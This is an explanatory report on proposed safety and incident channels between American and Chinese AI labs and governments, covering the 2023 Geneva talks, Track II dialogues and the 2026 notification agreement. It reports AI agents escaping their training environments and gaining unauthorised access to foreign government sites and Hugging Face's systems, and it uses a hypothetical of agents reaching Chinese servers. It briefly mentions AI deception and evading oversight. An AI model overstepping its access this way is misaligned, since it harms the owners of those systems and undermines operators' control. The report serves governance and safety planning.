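# Direct safety channels between American and Chinese AI laboratories

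## What a channel between rival labs would do

A lab-to-lab channel is a standing arrangement through which American and Chinese AI labs exchange safety information, either directly or through an agreed go-between. A lab here means a company or institute that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The channel has a narrow purpose, which is to let a lab that has found something dangerous in its own systems or a rival's tell the people who can act on it.

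Suppose a lab in San Francisco is training a model to work as an agent, carrying out tasks on computers by itself. One night an engineer reading the logs sees that some agents have left their test environment and got into servers in China. She can stop the training run, but she cannot tell what the agents left on those servers, whether the owner has noticed, or how the owner will interpret it. From the Chinese side, the traffic looks like an intrusion from an American address. Her company knows whom to call at its rivals in California and in Washington, but it has no number for anyone in Hangzhou or Beijing who would understand the message and could act before morning.

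The case is invented, but its first half has happened elsewhere. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Australian officials disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a public website in Australia during training in June. They called the incident "very serious", although the agent had reached no personal information. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Canadian government systems were also affected. Australia and Canada are American allies, but the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if agents reached sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States. He said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack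 was under way.

### The labs and the distance between them

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Chinese organizations that come up repeatedly are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute.

American and Chinese labs differ in how freely they release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their strongest models and sell access, though OpenAI also offers an open-weight family called gpt-oss. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all publish weights, and American companies build on them. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell,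 2026) notes that Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. The coding tool Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi.

DeepSeek recently set conditions on releasing its model weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its risk policy, which 刘 (2026) described in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The policy sorts each new model into three levels in each of four areas of risk: cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can be released after the ordinary safety tests. One that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs further analysis, strict mitigation and the approval of an internal ethics committee. For one that reaches the level of the leading closed models, there must be proof that the remaining risk is far enough below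 the company's red lines. DeepSeek tests every model meant for open release without the guardrails that protect its own website, because those guardrails are not included with the weights. Open release also limits how a lab can respond to a warning about a flaw. It can patch or withdraw a model it hosts, but once it has published the weights it can only correct the next version and tell users, because it cannot recall the existing copies.

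The gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the leading American model 2.7 percent ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026, in the Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. That figure predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September. Mozilla's September estimate, which Tom's Hardware cites, is just over four months, but it compares closed American models with open-weight rivals from anywhere, many of which are Chinese. Neither number measures dangerous capabilities, such as how well a model breaks into computers. If they are even roughly right, though, a hazard that a lab in California meets in spring could face a lab in Hangzhou by autumn, and a warning from the first lab would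 help the second prepare.

### How a danger in one country harms the other

Misuse is the most obvious way for risks to cross borders, since a criminal or terrorist group can use a model trained in another country. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of expert views from May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors as a leading example of a cross-border risk. Open weights increase the exposure. Global Times, citing a report by the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, puts Qwen downloads at 2 billion and the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448. A method for stripping the safeguards from one Qwen release might therefore work on many products, including American ones, whose makers have no contact with Alibaba's safety staff.

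Agents can also cross a border with no criminal involved. This happened in the opening case, and when OpenAI's agents reached government systems in Australia and Canada. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the victim was another American company. Loss of control is more serious. It occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot promptly stop it. The engineer in San Francisco has not lost control if she can end the run and nothing keeps going elsewhere. If the agents have copied themselves or left programs running on the Chinese servers, people in China are best placed to stop them and need to know what to look for.

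Theft is another risk. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets its capabilities without the lab's monitoring, account bans or refusals, and can use the model against targets in any country, including their own. The lab has strong commercial reasons to keep the theft quiet. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, differs from theft because it requires access only to the model's answers, not its weights. It is relevant here because American labs suspect Chinese labs of it, and that suspicion affects every other exchange between them.

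The remaining danger, Xiao warns, is that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Speed matters most for this risk, because a government that finds foreign AI agents in a power company's network must decide within hours whether the intrusion was deliberate. A prompt admission from the lab responsible, with technical details that the victim can check against its own logs, is evidence of an accident. The admission alone is weaker evidence than the checkable details, and even together they aren't proof, because an attacker could send the same message as cover.

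### Three links and three activities

Three links could carry such an admission. A government channel connects officials of the two states, and companies do not speak for themselves on it. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (VOA, 2026). A lab-to-lab channel would connect the developers themselves. The third link, from a lab to the other country's government, is weak. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. The refusal is not surprising, because the delegation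 arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models, but a company that refuses to meet foreign officials under normal conditions is unlikely to contact them in a crisis.

If the engineer's warning goes through governments, it passes from her managers to an American agency, then to a Chinese one, and only then to whoever runs the servers. Each step adds delay, and one technician's account of a fault arrives as a statement by a rival state. But the government route has authority, and it reaches the people who would order a retaliation, whom a call between two companies might not reach.

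Unofficial talks exist alongside all three links. In a Track II dialogue, experts meet without representing their governments; in Track 1.5 talks, officials also attend. Both kinds of talks can prepare a channel, but they are not channels themselves because they have nobody on duty.

Apart from who talks to whom, there is the matter of what they are doing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of American developers, complains that people use three terms interchangeably, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets them apart:

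- Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Labs, researchers and governments pool findings before anything has gone wrong, usually by choice, and they stop if they fear that a regulator or competitor will use the material against them.
- Incident reporting starts with a specific event that meets a set definition. A lab formally notifies a designated authority, in most cases because a law or agreement obliges it to.
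- Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it, in real time, mostly by the affected lab's own technical, legal and security staff.

The engineer's call fits none of these exactly. Like a report, it is prompted by an event, but it goes to a peer, no law requires it, and it is useful because it helps the response. Such a message is usually called an incident notification. It is a short, voluntary, factual statement that a serious AI failure, theft or misuse has happened or is under way. Keeping it separate from formal reporting matters in practice because, the Forum warns, companies will share less if taking part in a sharing arrangement exposes them to reporting duties. Between American and Chinese labs, the authorities on the other side of the border also belong to a rival power.

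### The six parts of a channel

Any channel, whatever it carries, has a sender, a trigger, a message, a route, a receiver and an action.

| Part | What the labs must settle beforehand | In the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who may speak for the lab, and whose consent they need | The head of security, on her own authority |
| Trigger | Which events call for a message | Agents on outside servers without permission |
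| Message | What goes in and what stays out | Times, network addresses, what the agents did, whether they have stopped |
| Route | Direct, through officials or through a go-between | A direct call, then a written copy |
| Receiver | Who answers, and with what authority | A duty officer at a Chinese lab |
| Action | What the receiver can do with the message | Alert the servers' owner, save the logs, brief officials |

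It is difficult to define which incidents should trigger a report. The Forum's brief argues that a broad definition makes serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, while a vague definition leads companies to interpret it differently. The government channel raises the same problem. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, wanted to know whether its text defined an incident as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

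The first message has to contain little detail. The Forum cautions against deadlines that assume a finished analysis of causes, because they produce early and unreliable reports. A lab might know within an hour that its agents are in someone else's network but need weeks to learn why. The law also limits what the message can include. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, so a conversation in a San Francisco meeting room can raise the same legal problem as an email to Beijing.

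Labs can also use a channel for vulnerability disclosure and reciprocal testing, neither of which has to concern a particular event. In vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a weakness tells those who can fix it before it becomes public. In reciprocal testing, each lab tests the other's model, or both run the same tests on their own models and compare results. Labs can also communicate through a clearinghouse, a third party that receives reports from rivals, removes details that identify or expose them, and passes on the rest. A clearinghouse is better suited to sharing lessons slowly than to urgent calls.

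The receiving lab needs a named person or duty desk that can be reached at any hour and has the authority to act on a warning. Without one, information fails to arrive because nobody has the job of receiving it, a problem the Forum's brief describes in sharing arrangements generally. In the incidents of 2026, the injured parties were a model-hosting platform and foreign government sites, not rival frontier labs, so a Chinese lab that took the engineer's call would often have to pass the warning to somebody else. It would still be useful because it could understand the technical account, judge whether it is plausible and vouch for it locally, but the channel would be only as good as that lab's contacts in China. The Forum similarly notes that a mechanism for receiving reports does not by itself supply the capacity to act on them.

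### What exists in December 2026

Such an arrangement already operates within the United States. In March 2025 the Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The first participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats to them such as attempted unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, though its brief gives no examples. In mid-September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had also been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

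Some of this cooperation is meant to protect against Chinese labs. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. NDTV Profit describes a Senate bill that would protect American labs from antitrust law when they warn each other about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and exfiltration attempts by Chinese companies.

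News searches for company contacts since September 2026 found no comparable standing channel between American and Chinese labs. Labs may have unreported private arrangements, but contacts known only to a few executives would be of little use to an engineer on the night shift. An OpenAI executive who spoke hopefully in September about working with China named communication between the two nations as the "starting place," according to the summary in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026).

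The searches found only one company contact, and no Chinese lab took part in it. In October a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing that does not train frontier models, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell, citing Politico, adds that Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia. The visit was closer to a Track II dialogue than to a channel between labs. According to Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, the American researchers were particularly curious whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. A working channel would have let them ask the Chinese companies the second question directly.

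## The Geneva talks of 2023 and the contacts that followed

OpenAI had discussed AI safety with Chinese experts before Concordia AI came to its offices in October 2026. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the unannounced meetings on 11 January 2024, and most of what the public knows about them comes from that report and the shorter articles that retold it.

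### What happened in Geneva

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened both meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, is the only person involved whom the retellings quote by name. In *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, Cohen (2024) quotes him as saying that he saw an opportunity to bring key American and Chinese actors together and mainly wanted to highlight the risks and opportunities of AI models shared across the globe.

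The rest of the account comes from anonymous sources, who told the Financial Times that the meetings let both sides discuss the technology's dangers and encourage investment in safety research. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) lists misinformation and threats to social cohesion among the shared concerns, and says the talks also covered technical cooperation and policy proposals. One attendee described the goal as international standards for safety and alignment, meaning AI systems that do what people intend. If this group agreed, the attendee said, "it makes it much easier to bring the others along". These accounts don't mention an exchange of emergency numbers or a promise by any participant to warn another.

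The accounts also disagree about the governments' role. Cohen reports that the White House knew the meetings were being planned. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the organisers went ahead after briefing American, British and Chinese officials. Firstpost says all three governments supported the meetings. Each version relies on an unnamed negotiator, and support is a much stronger claim than knowledge, so the safer reading is that the three governments knew and did not object. The difference matters to a company because a government that only knew about a meeting can disown it later.

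The claims about results are even less well supported. Cohen says the talks had an impact on the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and on Britain's AI summit that November. DailyAI says only that the talks may have contributed to such forums, and adds that outsiders know little about the outcome. The first Geneva meeting took place in the same month as the Security Council's, which left little time to influence it, and no official in these accounts confirms that the talks had any effect. A negotiator said the group intended to meet again to work on technical proposals for keeping AI systems in line with each society's laws and norms.

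### The empty chairs

ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of the largest Chinese companies developing AI, did not take part, according to Firstpost and DailyAI. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part either. Some of the coverage obscures the Chinese companies' absence. Il Sole 24 Ore's headline describes a summit between American and Chinese companies, and Firstpost opens by praising collaboration between the two countries' technology companies, though in both articles the Chinese participants come from universities and state-backed institutions. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* correctly describes a meeting between American companies and Chinese experts.

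This is the most important fact about Geneva for a lab-to-lab channel. A professor at Tsinghua can understand a technical warning and perhaps reach an official who would act on it, but he cannot stop a training run at ByteDance or read Baidu's logs. An American lab that left Geneva with his telephone number was better off than the engineer in the opening case, who had no number to call, but its warning would still have had to go through him. The meetings achieved less in the other direction, because they gave Chinese labs no contact at OpenAI to warn if they discovered a danger.

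The retellings give no reason for the Chinese companies' absence. The companies may have declined an invitation, or the organisers may never have sent one. A later organiser would want to know which, because a company that declined in 2023 will need a different approach from one that was never invited.

### Contacts since 2023

Lab staff and Chinese experts kept meeting after Geneva, and on a few occasions companies from both countries were involved in the same effort.

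| When | Contact | American side | Chinese side | Labs from both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2023 | Geneva talks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Tsinghua, state-backed institutions | No |
| From October 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Mainly scientists | Mainly scientists | Not as companies |
| December 2023 | Forum of Tsinghua and a Hong Kong university | Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft Research Asia | Academics | Unclear |
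| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Zhipu AI | Both signed, each for itself |
| October 2025 | Track II dialogue on the digital economy | Industry, former officials, academics | The same | Industry yes, labs unclear |
| Around September 2026 | Informal talks before the Washington summit | Counterparts of the Chinese side | Think tanks and technology companies | Possibly |
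| October 2026 | Concordia AI's visit | OpenAI | Concordia AI | No |

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the only agreement in this section with a Chinese frontier lab among the signers. Zhipu AI, the Beijing developer now called Z.ai, signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The commitments are voluntary, and each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) ranks Z.ai with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as makers of models nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, so Z.ai would be a natural participant in a safety channel. The text also commits signers to work toward sharing information, but it doesn't specify with whom.

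Compliance with the commitments has been poor. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it patchy worldwide and says that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments when the article appeared in 2025. It also describes a separate set of Chinese industry commitments, which companies renewed that year with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation. DeepSeek was missing from the renewal and published the summary of its own risk policy only in December 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites Concordia's finding that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. A lab that has not written down which capabilities it considers dangerous will struggle to tell a peer through a direct channel that a model has reached one of them, or to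 understand such a message from another lab.

Scientists have gone further than companies. Four senior researchers convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI ran it with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) places it at Ditchley Park in England, a few weeks before the British summit. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton attended another in Shanghai in July 2025. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior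 scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* shows that the subjects became more specific, moving from a general call for action to red lines for AI development and then to the danger of AI systems that deceive people. Lab employees may have attended, but the announcements present these as meetings of scientists, who sign as individuals. A joint statement on deception is still useful to a lab's safety team because it shows that respected people in both countries accept the problem as real.

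American lab staff also attended events run by Chinese institutions in the same period. In December 2023, representatives of Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft Research Asia were guests at a session on frontier AI safety, which Concordia AI chaired at a forum organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reports that companies from both countries also cooperated on security standards for the AI supply chain through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva group founded in 2023 under a UN framework. The standards cover data leaks and tampering, such as altering a model while it is being delivered to the user. This is the clearest case on record of American and Chinese companies doing safety work together. It was also the easiest kind of work to share, because a published standard contains no company's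 secrets and isn't needed urgently.

The closest thing to a meeting between labs came in the weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues report in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times report, that Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with their American counterparts. That description could cover anything from a meeting of two safety teams to a seminar attended by a few executives. Participants said that both sides worried about losing control of very powerful systems, and that the rivalry between Washington and Beijing made it harder to agree on guardrails.

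Later events showed how vulnerable such contacts are to political tension. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on American labs to slow down, and tied the proposal to measures that would keep the United States ahead of China, including limits on advanced chips and action against distillation. Xiao Qian, whose institute at Tsinghua had taken part in the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese safety experts were deeply worried and disappointed, and that the essay suggested there was less room for cooperation than they had expected. Anthropic had met with people from her university three years earlier. In the same weeks, American security agencies accused DeepSeek and Alibaba of distilling American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. These are companies that an American lab would most need to reach in an emergency, but any executive who met them that month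 would have had to justify it at home.

Tsinghua has been involved in almost every one of these contacts. It was represented in Geneva, supplied a convener of the scientists' dialogues, and helped organise the 2023 forum, and its people joined the 2026 talks. It also runs a dialogue with the Brookings Institution on AI and national security. Repeated meetings with the same university build useful familiarity, but they also mean that American labs know the people who study Chinese AI companies far better than they know the people who run them.

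### Counting a dozen dialogues

Thorbecke writes that Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen informal discussions of AI since 2023, but she doesn't list them. She calls for many more. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, attributes the number to Concordia AI, which counts 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West.

The difference in wording matters because a dozen meetings would be too few. Geneva accounts for two, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety for another four. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that dialogue's eighth round, held in Beijing in October 2025. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told public radio that she had joined several Track II discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone. With the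 meetings of the Brookings dialogue, the total easily passes twelve. The figure is plausible as a count of separate series, some of which have met many times.

Concordia's count measures how often Chinese and Western experts talk, not how often labs such as OpenAI and DeepSeek meet. A dialogue with Europeans would qualify, and the count includes talks where AI safety may be one topic among many. Concordia also hosts discussions of its own, so it takes part in the activity it tracks, though none of this makes the count wrong.

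### What the talks can do

People who run such dialogues claim modest benefits for them, and their best examples come from military affairs. Beijing cut off military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, says American officials then used Track II meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and negotiated the details through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in 2023. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of quiet dialogue with preparing the two leaders' later agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

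In both cases, someone with authority completed the work. Experts in a nuclear dialogue don't control the weapons, so they can only advise the people who do. AI labs are unusual because the people attending a meeting between them would work for the organisations that run the dangerous systems. If a lab sent its head of security with permission to agree on a procedure, the participants could settle in an afternoon what a Track II group could only recommend to someone else. Scientists and policy experts attended the Geneva talks from the American side, but no company attended from the Chinese side.

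Getting to know counterparts is still worthwhile. Sacks says that people speak more candidly in these settings because they don't have to reach a public consensus, and that she hears "a sense of shared vulnerability" there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written by Americans who had spoken at forums in Shanghai and Beijing, reports that some of the best conversations, including those with officials and industry representatives, took place in hallways and over meals. A safety researcher who has had dinner with a counterpart will be more patient with an odd message from him and may know whether he tends to exaggerate.

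Talks can also clarify vocabulary. Kimmel points out that Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI could refer to protecting users, or to protecting Chinese technology and national security from foreigners. An American lab that reports a "loss of control" to a Chinese lab needs to be sure the Chinese lab does not understand it as a political statement. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that participants share technical details of how to test for capabilities that would help a misaligned system evade oversight. That would give both sides the same names for the same behaviour. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Siddiqui and colleagues, addresses companies more directly. It says international industry groups should either admit Chinese companies to existing dialogues or set up a separate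 track with them, particularly on content provenance, the tracing of where an image or text came from. Content provenance is a cautious starting point because it is far from anything a lab would want to hide.

Some contacts lead to new institutions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a group of internationally connected policy experts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, after the British summit. They designed it both to join global discussions of frontier risks and to suit China's domestic politics.

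### Where they fall short

The Geneva meetings were less secret than the headlines suggested. They stayed out of the press for about six months, but three governments reportedly knew of them throughout. Cohen's article for the Daily Caller News Foundation described the talks as covert and Tsinghua as "CCP-backed", though it also says that the White House had been aware of the plans. According to Firstpost, the three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment. A lab has to assume that whatever its staff say in such talks will reach both governments, and possibly the press. That is tolerable when discussing standards, but it would discourage anyone from describing an unfixed flaw in a product, or admitting that AI agents had escaped their lab's control, unless the participants had first agreed in writing on who may pass on what information.

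The unofficial dialogues have lasted better than one might expect, but they meet too infrequently for an emergency. They continued after the two governments' own AI talks lapsed following a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which is described in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). In Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026), the organisers of the Brookings dialogue attribute its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Yet Beran's committee was expecting its next meeting in a couple of months, and the January 2024 accounts record an intention to hold more Geneva talks but give no schedule. People also change jobs, so a contact from 2023 may have left.

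The participants may be too hopeful. Kimmel asked two small groups to rate twelve possible topics for a dialogue between the two governments, judging each topic's value and its chance of real progress. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The seven former officials, who had negotiated with Beijing, gave only two topics better than even odds: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The six people from Track II and AI safety circles were more optimistic about nearly everything. The poll can't settle which group is right, because it had only thirteen respondents, drawn from one researcher's connections and their referrals. It also covered dialogue between governments, not companies. Still, the results are consistent with the worry that these meetings attract people who already believe in them.

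That may explain a contradiction in the reports from 2026. Participants in the September talks told the Financial Times that both sides feared losing control of AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on observations at that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, however, judges that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support from Chinese authorities, and that cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical threats from criminals and terrorists has better prospects. Chan says much the same of company founders, who think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off because they have less computing power. Academics at Tsinghua may be sincere about the danger but unrepresentative of the companies, and only direct contact with the companies would show this.

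In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which is about talks between governments, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that Washington should pair a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR in a report carried by KPBS that Track II dialogues can buy time and prepare the ground, but need some support from both governments to work at all. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, raises the doubt that bears most directly on labs. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says that after a major security incident China might respond as it did to COVID-19 and withhold information about what had happened. If she is right, engineers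 at Chinese labs could be ordered not to contact their American counterparts, even where a direct channel exists.

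## The government incident channel and the role left for companies

The American and Chinese governments held a single meeting on AI in Geneva, in May 2024, and took more than two years after that to agree on an emergency line. At the end of November 2026, there was still no public sign that the line worked.

### From Geneva to the White House

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again at their Beijing summit in May 2026. By early September, officials were preparing the first talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. One source expected Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, to lead the Chinese side, but also mentioned Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. The role went to He Lifeng, so he and Bessent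 negotiated the AI channel as well as tariffs.

They met in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. On Sunday 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) records. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". On 24 September a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman gave more detail, saying that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He must have meant the first under that mechanism, since the Geneva meeting came two years earlier.

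Trump seemed to take the opposite position when he posted on the morning of the 24th that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes this as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy aren't fully consistent. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a notification line does not limit what any company may build, so a president who dislikes regulation can still accept one.

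The heads of two American labs had asked for something similar the day before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that governments should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Both men were addressing governments. Bessent and He began with the alert system that Amodei had put last. Their order is easier because a warning can be useful before anyone has agreed on how to verify commitments.

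### Two versions of one sentence

The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. The American text provides for a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a further exchange of views "by November 2026". The Chinese text refers instead to "AI incidents" and schedules the exchange "in November 2026". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use this term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text.

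The two texts probably cover the same events, because the administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers ordinarily use the word for a system far beyond human ability, and under that definition the American text would not cover any incident so far.

The more important change is that neither published sentence limits the channel to incidents that could affect national security, as Bessent's proposal of 20 September did. The published wording might therefore cover an AI agent that strays into a public website and reaches no personal information, even if the proposal would not have. On 10 November Bessent narrowed the scope again. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation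 and competition* (2026). He did not define "serious" in the reported remarks.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases him as wanting either side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents "involving its models". But companies and institutes build the models, and the US government can warn Beijing about an escaped agent only if a lab has reported it. Open weights also make it harder to decide which country a model belongs to. If a company in Texas runs a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen and the resulting agent breaks into a Chinese hospital, the model came from China, but the Texas company is running it and holds the logs. A workable rule would make the country where the system is running responsible for the warning, because somebody there can switch it off.

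### Shenzhen and after

Officials were supposed to work out the details around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported shortly beforehand. Trump and Xi met there on the 19th. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. By its own account, China promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

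Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought some guardrails, at least minimal ones, would be positive. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said the two had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. That is a bad sign for a channel whose main unsettled term is "incident", though presidents rarely draft definitions themselves.

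Bessent reported the one concrete result, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. If both governments confirm it, the commitment goes beyond Biden and Xi's earlier understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. It does not help the engineer in the opening case, because no commander ordered her agents onto Chinese servers. Bessent's reported remarks did not mention the incident channel.

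The next AI dialogue was due a week later. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and said the two teams had been settling the agenda and participants online and in person. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, still expected a meeting that month. A few news searches found no report that it took place. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, since the two governments could have met quietly, but they would normally announce who answers a working line. The leaders' next scheduled opportunity to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

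Placing the channel within the trade talks makes it vulnerable to trade disputes. If either side walks out over chips, the people who are supposed to staff, or at least design, the AI line will leave too. United Daily News reports that preparations for the second dialogue also ran through the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Trade relations were strained in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires in January.

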